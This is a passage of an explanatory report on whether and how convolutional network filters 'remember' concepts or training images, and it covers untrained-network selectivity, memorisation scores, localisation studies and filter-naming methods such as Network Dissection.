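# What it means for a convolutional filter to remember something after training

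## Convolutional filters and the claim that they remember

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to recognise patterns in images or other data arranged in a grid. Most of its layers consist of filters, small grids of numbers that the network applies at every position of its input. A training procedure sets those numbers by running the network on many labelled examples and adjusting them after each batch to reduce its mistakes. Researchers were already using such networks to recognise written characters in the 1990s. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, trace their present popularity to 2012, when AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, beat the best earlier methods in a contest to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

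A convolutional filter is a much simpler object than words like "know" and "remember" suggest, and those words can mean several different things when people apply them to a filter. People often describe convolutional networks as if every filter had learned one thing and kept it, so that one filter knows dog heads and another knows snow. This description is attractive because it would make a network readable, since a list of what each filter knows would also be a list of what the network knows.

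### What a filter computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A filter has a small window, say three pixels by three, and one weight for every number inside the window. To calculate the filter's output at one position, the program multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then moves the window along a step and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. The grid of outputs is the filter's feature map, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps.

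(Strictly speaking this operation is cross-correlation, and a true convolution would flip the filter first. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of a free online textbook, explains why nobody in the field minds: training would find the flipped weights instead, and the outputs would be the same.)

Most networks then apply a further step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces every negative output by zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. In symbols, with x for the input, w for the weights, b for the bias, c for the channel, and u and v for the place within the window:

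a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v))

where the sum runs over all channels and all places in the window. That is all a filter does.

A small example shows how such a sum can detect something. Take a black-and-white image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a filter with these nine weights and a bias of zero:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

On a patch whose columns are 0, 0, 1 (dark on the left, light on the right), the right-hand column contributes 1 three times and the rest contributes nothing, so the output is 3. On a uniform patch, the left column cancels the right one and the output is 0, however bright the patch. When the filter slides over a six-by-six-pixel image whose left half is black and right half is white, the window fits in four positions across. Each row of the feature map is 0, 3, 3, 0, so the 3s form a vertical stripe at the image's edge between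 black and white.

"Vertical-edge filter" is a good name for this filter, though even here it is not exact. An edge that runs from light to dark gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the filter doesn't respond to half of all vertical edges. A diagonal edge, with rows 0, 0, 0 then 0, 0, 1 then 0, 1, 1, gives 2. An activation of 1 could come from either a faint vertical edge with a third of the full contrast or a single white pixel on black. A bias of −2.5 would remove most of these other cases, because only a nearly perfect edge would then give a positive activation, but the filter would also stop responding to faint edges.

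Dive into Deep Learning describes a similar filter with just two weights, 1 and −1, and concludes that it "only detects vertical edges". The evidence is that the filter outputs only zeros when the image is turned on its side, so that the edges run horizontally. A diagonal edge would have produced non-zero outputs, which readers can test in one of the exercises at the end of the chapter. The slip is small, but it shows how easily a description of a filter can go further than the test supports, even when anyone can check every number by hand.

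### From one layer to the next

The filters of the second layer take the stack of feature maps from the first layer as input, rather than the photograph. The third layer's input is the stack from the second, and so on. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes several networks of this kind, including VGG-16, which much of the later research on filters examined. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, all with three-by-three windows. The first layer has 64 filters and the last ones have 512 each. At five points a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the feature maps. Three final layers, which are not convolutional, turn the last feature maps into scores for a thousand classes.

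Stacking convolutional layers lets deeper filters respond to larger regions of the image. The region that can affect an activation is called its receptive field. For a first-layer filter in VGG-16, this is three pixels by three. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two such layers in a row give a receptive field of five by five, and three give seven by seven. At the last convolutional layer in their layout, counting the pooling steps, the receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A filter with a three-by-three window could therefore respond to something as big as a dog's head. These sizes are upper limits, though. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, cite work that measured the region that really matters to an activation and found it smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

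Simonyan and Zisserman chose small filters partly to save weights. If every layer has C channels, three layers of three-by-three filters need 27C² weights, while a single layer of seven-by-seven filters would need 49C² to cover the same area. This choice also affects where the network's knowledge is located, because detecting a pattern seven pixels wide, which one filter could have done alone, now takes filters in three successive layers.

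### Why nobody can read a deep filter from its weights

Looking at a first-layer filter's weights can show what the filter responds to. In AlexNet, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, each first-layer filter has 11 × 11 × 3 weights and a bias, and the network applies the same 364 numbers at 55 × 55 positions. Because the weights line up with the red, green and blue of the image, anyone can print them as a small colour picture. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* does this for a public copy of AlexNet, and the pictures are interpretable. One filter responds to a round green spot on red, and another to a diagonal red strip on blue.

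The method works poorly on the second layer. Each second-layer filter in Fleuret's copy of AlexNet has 64 five-by-five grids, and he finds it difficult to understand exactly what these filters do. In LeNet, a much smaller network that learns to read handwritten digits, the first-layer filters look like edges in various orientations, which is reasonable for digits, but he again finds the second-layer filters harder to interpret.

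The problem is worse in the deep layers of VGG-16. A filter needs one grid of weights for each input channel, so a three-by-three filter that reads 512 channels has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. Each weight multiplies the activation of an earlier filter rather than the brightness of a pixel. For a filter in the last two layers, each of those earlier filters also has 4,608 weights. Their inputs are the activations of still earlier filters, and so on back to the image.

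A deep filter is hard to interpret partly because it has many weights, and partly because what those weights detect depends on the layers below. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for channel 7, a weight of −1 for channel 8, and zeros elsewhere. If channel 7 carries vertical edges and channel 8 horizontal ones, the filter responds to vertical edges that have no horizontal edge on top of them. If the two filters that produce those channels were swapped, this filter would respond to horizontal edges instead, even though its own weights had not changed. A sentence like "this filter knows dog heads" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the filter and every layer beneath it. To test that claim, researchers have to run images through the network and record the activations.

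### Four things "remember" can mean

Writers differ considerably in what they attribute to a filter. MIT's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) define an image filter as a function that detects a pattern in a local neighbourhood of pixels, a modest definition that also covers hand-written edge filters. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) says that filters "become feature detectors" after training. The word "memorized" comes from *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (2018), in which Zhang, Cao and colleagues open by asking how many types of patterns are "memorized by each convolutional filter". They use "pattern" to mean a specific object part or texture. Zhang and Zhu repeat the question almost word for word in their survey.

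Zhang and colleagues say that a filter in the upper layers usually represents a mixture of object parts, such as the head and neck of a horse, although the phrase out of context suggests that each filter stores one item. They criticise most earlier methods for assuming a single concept per filter, and they built a method to separate the patterns.

Part of the confusion is that "remember" has at least four senses here.

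In the weakest sense, saying that a filter remembers means only that its weights stay fixed after training. The program saves them and uses them unchanged for every new image. This is true of all filters, including random ones saved before training began. In a network like VGG-16, the weights are also the only thing that carries over from one image to the next, because the network doesn't keep the activations from earlier images.

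In a second sense, a filter remembers something if it has a tuned response, meaning that some inputs make it respond much more strongly than others. The edge filter meets this definition because it outputs 3 for one patch and 0 for another. A person need not be able to name the inputs that produce the strongest responses.

The third sense does require it. In this sense, the filter has knowledge of a nameable concept, which is any property of images that one can describe and label, such as "dog head" or "snow". Formally, the label specifies where in an image the concept is present, or the probability that it is present. The memory claim is that a filter has such knowledge and that training put it there, which is usually what people mean when they say that a filter remembers something.

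Finally, "memorize" can mean storing a particular training example, so that someone could recover the original photograph. This is different from knowing a concept, and a single filter is unlikely to do it. One training image for VGG-16 contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, about 33 times the number of weights in one of the network's largest filters. The whole network, with 138 million parameters by Simonyan and Zisserman's count, could store some images, but we would learn little from that about what any one filter detects.

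### Six conditions for a full memory claim

If someone says that a certain filter remembers dog heads, in the full sense that the words invite, six things have to be true.

1. Training produced the response. A tuned response is no proof of learning, since the edge filter has one and a person can write it down in a minute. Dive into Deep Learning shows the other way to get there. The chapter's program starts with two random weights, compares the filter's output with the feature map it ought to give, and corrects the weights ten times. In one run they end at about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the hand-written 1 and −1. In that toy case the starting point is known. For a filter in a large network, somebody has to make the comparison with the untrained state.

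2. The name fits. Where the filter responds strongly, the named concept is really there. "Vertical edge" does reasonably well by this standard, with diagonal edges as the blemish.

3. The filter covers the concept and little else. It should respond to most instances of the concept, and unrelated things should leave it near zero. Looking only at a filter's strongest responses cannot establish either. The edge filter fails on coverage, because it gives zero for every edge from light to dark. A filter that responds to the head and the neck of a horse fails the other half of the condition if its name is "horse head".

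4. The knowledge sits in that filter, and not only in a combination of filters. Take the edge filter and its mirror image, and add their two feature maps. The sum picks out vertical edges of both kinds, which neither filter does alone, so "vertical edge, either way round" belongs to the pair. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, another chapter of the same textbook, warns that this may be the normal situation. Training makes the channels of a layer jointly useful, and what detects an edge may be "some direction in channel space", that is, a weighted combination of the layer's filters, and no single channel.

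5. The network uses it. A filter could respond to snow without a single error while the later layers give its channel weights close to zero, in which case the network's answers would be the same without it. Zhang and Zhu describe a network for judging the attributes of faces whose score for "lipstick" hardly changed when people masked the mouth or pasted in a different one. Whatever that network's filters detected about mouths, the lipstick score cannot have depended on it much.

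6. It persists. The filter should still respond to the same concept after further training, or on images of another kind. Fixed weights are not enough for this even if nobody touches the filter itself, because retraining the layers below changes what its weights multiply. The issue is a practical one. Zhang and colleagues took a VGG-16 that had already learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and trained all its convolutional layers again to tell one category of animal from background, before they examined its filters. What they found in a filter need not be what was there after the first round.

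The demands in this list come from the literature, but their order is this report's own. Many authors claim only the second, that a name fits, and should not be faulted for leaving the other five unproven. Still, readers can easily assume all six from a phrase like "the snow filter", and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

An output explanation describes why the whole network gave a certain answer, for one image or in general. It might, for instance, mark the regions of a photograph that contributed most to the label "dog". None of the six is an explanation of this kind. An output explanation can be correct even if no single filter stands for dogs, and knowing that a filter responds very precisely to dog heads may not explain the network's answer.

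## What training adds to a filter

To claim that a filter remembers something, we must first show that training produced its response. The obvious control is the same network before training, when its filters hold random numbers but can already compute feature maps for any photograph. If a filter responds to faces after training and nothing in the untrained network does, then training produced the response. Researchers who made this comparison found that it isn't always so simple.

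### Selective responses in untrained networks

Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights from a zero-mean Gaussian distribution and never trained it. They then ran 200 rendered images of each of nine kinds of object through it, including toilets, sofas, monitors, beds and chairs. Even a random network will respond differently to two sets of images if one set is brighter, so they matched the classes for luminance, contrast, and object size and location. They also placed every object on a scrambled background.

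The activations were recorded in Conv5, the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters that each produce a 13 by 13 feature map. Here, a unit is one position in one feature map, so the layer has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. A unit was toilet-selective if its activations were significantly higher for toilets than for the other eight classes and for scrambled toilets (P < 0.001 in a rank-sum test, which compares two groups of numbers by their ranks).

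Over 20 random networks, an average of 565 units were selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six classes had about 32 each. With this many units and this threshold, chance alone would produce about 22 selective units per class if the test pooled all the non-target images. The counts of about 32 therefore mean little, but chance doesn't explain the 565 units for toilets.

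Toilet units also kept their preference as the object turned through a range of about 105 degrees. Cheon and colleagues traced this to the random wiring. Units that respond to the object from any viewpoint get roughly equal input from units in the layer below that each prefer a different view, and in a large random network some such combinations occur by chance.

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021), reported an average of 250 face-selective units in the Conv5 layer of an untrained AlexNet, or 0.58% of the layer, and almost none in the first two layers. These units responded less to scrambled faces than to whole ones, so local details such as eyes can't explain the preference. They also preferred faces in four sets of images that had not been used to select them. But faces may be an easy case. When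 the group tested the thousand classes of ImageNet, they found selective units for only 39, and classes with a simple overall shape tended to have more such units.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* describes units in an untrained network that respond most strongly to a particular number of items. A third of these units responded most strongly to images with no items. Most of the untrained units responded most strongly to numbers at either end of the range, and their responses varied more than those in the trained version.

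Baek and colleagues found face-selective units at particular positions in particular feature maps, which does not show that a random filter can be a face detector. A filter that remembered faces should respond to a face wherever it appeared. In their results, selectivity differs from one position to another even though all positions in a feature map share the same weights, so they treat each position as a separate unit. No filter produced many more face units than the rest.

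The preferences may also be unreliable. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 36 trained networks and 20 untrained ones for units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, using images that neuroscientists use to find such regions in the brain. They applied a much stricter threshold (t > 7, or a P value of about 7 × 10⁻¹²) and checked the selected units on a second set of images. All the trained networks passed and none of the untrained ones did. At a looser threshold (t > 3), some untrained units qualified, but their preferences did not hold up consistently on the second set. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that training is essential for category selectivity.

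This disagreement is only partly about where to set the threshold, because Baek and colleagues also tested new images and got the opposite result. The safest reading is that untrained networks have weak preferences for a few visually simple classes, which a low threshold for selectivity will detect.

### Networks with frozen random filters

Another kind of experiment fixes some filters at random values and trains the rest of the network. If the network still performs well, its accuracy did not depend on training those filters.

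According to *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022), different networks trained on ImageNet end up with very similar first-layer filters, which look nothing like the random ones they started from. In the same study, several VGG networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with their first layers frozen at their random starting values. The difference in performance between these networks and normally trained ones almost disappeared as the networks got deeper, so a deep enough network can do without trained first-layer filters.

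*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) goes further and freezes every filter whose window covers more than one pixel. Some networks still perform well, namely those that follow these filters with one-by-one convolutions. A one-by-one filter has a window of a single pixel, so all it can do is take a weighted sum of the feature maps at each position. Because convolution is linear, a weighted sum of feature maps is the same as the feature map of a weighted sum of filters:

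α₁(w₁ ∗ x) + α₂(w₂ ∗ x) = (α₁w₁ + α₂w₂) ∗ x

The arbitrary two-weight filters (1, 2) and (3, 1) are not edge filters, but −0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second gives (1, −1), the vertical-edge filter from the textbook example. A network that learns the numbers −0.8 and 0.6 therefore gains an edge detector without changing either random filter. This equivalence holds only if no ReLU comes between the filters and the weighted sum. Networks without one-by-one layers are limited to whatever the random filters happen to detect, and the study predicts lower accuracy for them.

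A network whose filters stay frozen during training can still learn a great deal, but everything it learns is in the weights that combine the filters. Examining the filters one at a time would show nothing that training added.

### Why selectivity is not enough

Saying that a filter remembers a concept implies that training caused its response to that concept. If an untrained network can contain responses that favour a concept, then observing such a response after training cannot establish that training caused it. Training may still have contributed, but showing this requires measuring what changed.

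Cheon and colleagues predict that experience would strengthen the selectivity and widen the range of viewpoints, but they did not measure the effect of training. Baek and colleagues measured it by training AlexNet on three image collections: 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, the original ImageNet, and ImageNet with added face images. They then compared the face units with those in untrained networks, using an index of how strongly a unit prefers faces.

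When faces were added to the training images, the index rose and a simple classifier that read the face units got better at telling faces from other objects. Both fell when faces were removed. This is good evidence that training matters, since the outcome depended on the training images. Two results are surprising, though. The networks trained on faces had fewer face units than the untrained ones. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens strongly tuned units and prunes weak ones. Training on the original ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class called "face", also lowered the index. Someone who credits ImageNet training for a face unit in an ordinary trained AlexNet could therefore be wrong about the direction of the effect.

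The experiment compares whole populations of units, so it cannot show what happened to any one of them. To claim that training made this filter a face filter, a researcher would need the same filter's responses from before and after. (When during training a filter acquires its concept is a further question, for a later section.)

Training also changes what the rest of the network does with a filter's response. In an untrained AlexNet the later layers are random too, so nothing there turns a face unit's activation into the answer "face". The detection results in both Korean studies come from a support vector machine, a separate classifier that the researchers trained on labelled examples, so even those results required some learning outside the filters. Random features are more limited on harder tasks. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that when only a final layer was trained on top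 of an untrained network, it recognised facial expressions with about 16% accuracy, close to guessing, whichever layer it read from. Accuracy in recognising whose face it was never exceeded 14%.

### Learning a pattern and memorising an image

The control for memorising one particular image, rather than learning a pattern that many images share, is to train the network without that image and see what changes.

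Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this control to define a memorisation score. For a training image x,

mem(x) = P(correct label for x, if x is in the training set) − P(correct label for x, if x is left out)

These are probabilities because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Suppose someone trains ten networks on a collection that includes an odd photograph of a bee, and nine of them label it correctly. She then trains ten more without it, and only two get it right. The score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so labelling the photograph correctly depends mostly on having trained on it. For a typical photograph of a bee, the two probabilities might be 1.0 and 0.98. The score is only 0.02 because networks can learn to label it from the other bee photographs.

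The score concerns only the label, so a high value doesn't mean that anyone could recover the photograph from the weights. The score also describes the training procedure as a whole, not any individual filter.

Leaving out 50,000 images one at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, each containing 70% of the images, so about 1,400 networks had trained on any given image and 600 had not. They estimated that 32% of the images had scores of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring ones were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing the 32% lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

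This supports Feldman's earlier explanation. Collections of photographs contain many rare kinds of thing, each with perhaps one example, and a network can only get the next instance right if it memorised the first. Nothing in the data distinguishes a useful rare example from a mistake, so the network memorises both. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern in networks that generate images, which are more likely to reproduce training images that have few close neighbours in the training set.

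Feldman and Zhang also tested where memorisation happens, using a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) already trained on all of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They retrained only the last layer, thousands of times, on random subsets of the images. If the last layer did the memorising, leaving images out at this stage should have produced high scores. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, against 18,099 when the whole network was retrained each time. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. Those layers are almost all convolutional, so filters must be involved, but the result does not show whether the memorisation depends on a few filters or thousands.

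### Tracing a memorised image to a few channels

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, went looking for the answer. They mostly used ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, and gave 10% of the training images a wrong label at random. A network can only reproduce such a label by memorising it, which makes these images convenient to study. (Morcos and colleagues, whose work belongs to a later section, trained networks on nothing but random labels.)

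In a first experiment on whole layers, researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those images. The other layers must have held the information needed to do this, so none of those reset layers was indispensable on its own.

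They then tested individual channels. For a chosen image, a search finds the channel that matters most to that image and least to the rest of the training set, sets its activations to zero, and repeats this until the network changes its answer. The search averages over several slightly noisy copies of the image so that it doesn't exploit a weakness specific to one exact input. On average, it had to zero 5.1 channels to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the memorised images needed fewer than ten. The channels were spread across many layers.

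The figure of 5.1 counts the channels whose removal breaks the answer, which need not be the channels that store it. A wrong label conflicts with everything else the network learned about similar images, so the network's answer may have had little support, and a small disturbance might change it. Maini and colleagues have some evidence that the effect is specific, because the network's accuracy on the remaining training images was about 10% higher after removing channels for a mislabelled image than after doing so for a correctly labelled one. But correctly labelled images required removing about three times as many channels, so some of that gap is to be expected.

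Their second result is easier to interpret. In a method they call example-tied dropout, some channels stay active throughout training, while each training image also has a few channels of its own that are active only when that image is in the batch. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific channels. These were the results on CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy on | All channels active | Image-specific channels off |
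|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images (wrong label) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network lost nearly everything it had memorised and became slightly better on new images. Most of the supposedly correctly labelled images it now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original collection, which fits Feldman and Zhang's account. Ordinary dropout, which switches channels off at random during training, left accuracy on the mislabelled images at 99.5%.

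A training method can put memorisation in a known set of channels. Ordinary training reserves no channels for it, and the method doesn't show that a normal network is organised in the same way.

### Image and class in the same channel

A network can memorise images without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled photographs, typically by learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) adapts the leave-one-out idea to such networks. It counts an image as memorised if the image's altered versions get much more similar outputs from a network that trained on it than from one that did not.

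Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, brought the question down to single channels. Their score, UnitMem, takes the training image that gives a channel its highest average activation, m, and compares it with the average over all other training images, r:

UnitMem = (m − r) / (m + r)

If one image gives 3 and the others average 0.5, the score is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71. A score of 1 means that only one image activates the channel. Wang and colleagues also computed a version for classes, which measures how much a channel favours one class over the others.

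One experiment compared two ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with labels and one without. In the network trained without labels, most channels in every layer scored higher for a single image than for a class. The network trained with labels was similar in the early layers, but in the deeper ones most channels scored higher for a class. Networks like VGG-16 are also trained with labels, so if their deep filters remember anything, it is more likely to be something about a class than about one photograph.

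UnitMem has the same weakness as selectivity. Some image will always activate a filter most strongly, even if the filter is random, and the formula doesn't compare the network with one that never trained on that image. Wang and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. When they trained chosen channels further on a single image, the channels' scores rose, as they should. The images that most strongly activated the highest-scoring channels also tended to have high leave-one-out scores. Finally, switching off the 10% of channels with the highest UnitMem cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 49%, compared with 57% for random channels. This last test shows that the high-scoring channels are important to the network, but they could be important for reasons unrelated to memorising.

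Later work with the same score suggests that the pattern depends on the type of network. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* (2025) applied the score to networks that generate an image in stages. In one of them, memorisation spread over more neurons as the scale of the generated image increased.

### Can anyone remove a memorised image?

If a few units store an image, removing them should stop the network from reproducing it. Some of the clearest tests come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. These models sometimes reproduce a training photograph almost pixel for pixel, which is memorising in the full sense. Most of the units in question are in the layers that bring in the text, so the evidence applies to convolutional filters only by analogy.

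*Finding NeMo* (2024) presents a method for finding individual neurons that activate unusually strongly for the prompt of a memorised image. Switching them off largely stopped the model from reproducing the image. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the images were gone, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model with 500 known memorised prompts. Instead of using the original prompt, they searched for other numerical inputs that might bring the image back.

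Before any removal, the model could reproduce 98% of the memorised images that matched the originals most closely. After NeMo, it reproduced 20% from the original prompts and 99% from the altered inputs. After a second removal method, it reproduced none from the original prompts and 72% from the altered inputs. The search for these inputs produced no copies of images the model had not memorised, so it wasn't simply forcing the model to produce any chosen image. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different inputs for the same image produced different activations, and that the two removal methods identified different weights as responsible. They conclude that this kind of memorisation is not local.

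The dispute continues. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) locates memorisation in small groups of neurons called attention heads, and reports that the heads it selects contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo found, or 77% in the first four layers. The two methods agree fairly well, but both start from the original prompt, and Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that blocking the route from the prompt can leave the image in the model.

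## How a filter is given a name

Anyone who claims that a filter remembers something has to name the concept it remembers. Researchers can't read the concept from a deep filter's weights, so they run a probe dataset, a collection of images chosen for the purpose, through the trained network and look for a description that fits the places where the filter responds strongly. They have several procedures for doing this, each of which limits in advance the names a filter can receive.

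### Looking at the strongest responses

The simplest way to name a filter is to sort images by the filter's highest activation and look at the top few, with the patch that produced the activation highlighted. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) used names that people had written this way for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Three people independently described each filter's top patches in a short phrase and gave a confidence score. The most common phrase became the filter's name, or the most confident one if all three disagreed, and raters then judged whether the name was valid. In the first layer, 57 of the 96 filters got an accepted name, usually a colour. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 did, and 114 of those names were objects.

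Raters can describe a filter in any words they like, but they see only the patches that activate it most strongly. A filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer outputs 13 × 13 = 169 numbers per image, or 1.69 million over 10,000 images, but the raters saw only 15 patches. Someone who named the edge filter from the first section this way would see crisp vertical edges and would not learn that it also responds to diagonal ones.

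### Synthesising an image

Activation maximisation replaces the search through photographs with a calculation. The program starts from an image of random noise and works out, for every pixel, how much the filter's activation would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change form the gradient. The program then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the calculation many times (this is gradient ascent):

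x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the activation and η is the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights instead of the images.

For the edge filter we can do this by hand, ignoring the ReLU. The gradient at each pixel is the weight that multiplies it, which is −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. The values would change forever, so the program has to limit them to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the patch ends up black on the left and white on the right. The middle column still holds the noise it started with, and you can't tell from the picture that this column has no effect on the filter's output.

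Researchers can make such pictures look more natural by adding constraints. Zhou and colleagues mention one approach that adjusts the input of a second, image-generating network instead of the pixels. The pictures may be easier to recognise, but some of their recognisable features then come from the generator.

The result is a picture rather than a name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) object in *Network Dissection* that such visualisations "themselves must be interpreted", and built a procedure that outputs a word.

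### Network Dissection

Network Dissection needs images in which each concept's location is already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"). It has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped words for position such as "left", and kept only concepts with at least ten images. They count 1,197 concepts, although the categories in their table add up to 1,376.

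The procedure for one filter has five steps.

1. Record the filter's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image. The program uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values by blending the nearest old ones.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
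4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels of each concept, using intersection over union:

   IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled, or both)

The intersection and the union are each totaled over the whole dataset, leaving out images that have no labels of the concept's category. If the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04, the filter counts as a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass, the filter is named for the one with the highest IoU.

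The procedure makes three assumptions that later methods try to relax: the name has to be in Broden, each filter gets one best label, and only strong activations count. A feature map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions, and 0.5% of 169 is about 0.85, so a filter in that layer marks less than one position per image on average.

A filter can pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04 when most of the pixels it marks lie outside the concept. Suppose a filter marks 520 pixels, a concept covers 520 pixels, and the two regions share 40. Together they cover 520 + 520 − 40 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 40 / 1,000 = 0.04, although only 40 / 520 = 7.7% of each region overlaps with the other. With one more shared pixel, the filter would exceed the cut-off and could be named a "dog" filter, even though about 92% of the pixels it marks are not on a dog.

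An overlap of 40 pixels is still much more than we would expect by chance. If 520 pixels make up 0.5% of the images, two unrelated regions of that size would share between two and three pixels on average. But the procedure picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts, which makes a large overlap by chance more likely.

The size of a concept also affects whether a filter can be named after it. A filter marks roughly 0.5% of all pixels, whatever it detects. If a concept covers 20% of them, even a filter whose marked pixels all lie on that concept scores only about 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, which is too low to earn the name. By the same arithmetic, a filter can hardly ever be named after a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels.

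A filter with a low IoU can also be a fairly good detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) revised the procedure, keeping the top 1% of activations and replacing Broden's human labels with a second network that outlines 1,825 concepts. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, one filter matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet a simple threshold on its highest activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A filter that responded only to the tails of airplanes could find every airplane and still have a low IoU, because IoU compares outlines.

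*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* reach an IoU of only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of filters that count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks much the same. This is a reasonable defence of the cut-off for comparing networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular filter deserves its name.

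### How many filters get a name

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last convolutional layers of five kinds of network and counted the different concepts that at least one filter matched. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But the wider networks have more filters that could match a concept, and when Zhou and colleagues divided each count by the number of filters, VGG came first.

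Several filters can have the same name, so this ratio isn't quite the share of filters with a name. In the VGG-16 from 2020, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, for a total of 93 different names, or about one for every five or six filters. According to the 2023 critique, as many as 37 filters in a ResNet match "airplane", and only a small fraction of that network's filters pass the cut-off at all. The 2022 method in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* ranks concepts by their relevance to a prediction, and divides each concept's total by the number of filters with its name to account for this unevenness.

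The names also depend on what the network was trained to do. Networks trained on scenes had more named filters than networks trained on objects, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes containing many objects. AlexNets trained on unlabelled images had many texture filters but few object filters. One that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour filters, presumably because it never received colour as input. A filter can also be named after something that was not a training class. The network with the airplane filter was trained on scene classes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and had no "airplane" class.

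When Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 filters to 768, they found many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 filters, did not add significantly more.

### Writing the name as a formula

Some filters respond to more than one thing, and the combination still makes sense. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a GoogLeNet filter that responds to both horses and dogs. A procedure that keeps only one label per filter has to leave out either horses or dogs.

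In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) name a filter with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Each concept is a map of ones and zeros, so a formula produces another such map, and the same IoU measures how well the formula fits the filter. The difficulty is the number of formulas, since the 1,105 concepts they used can be combined with OR, AND and AND NOT into about 12 billion formulas of three concepts.

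They therefore used beam search. The program scores all the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It extends each of these with every other concept and connective, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

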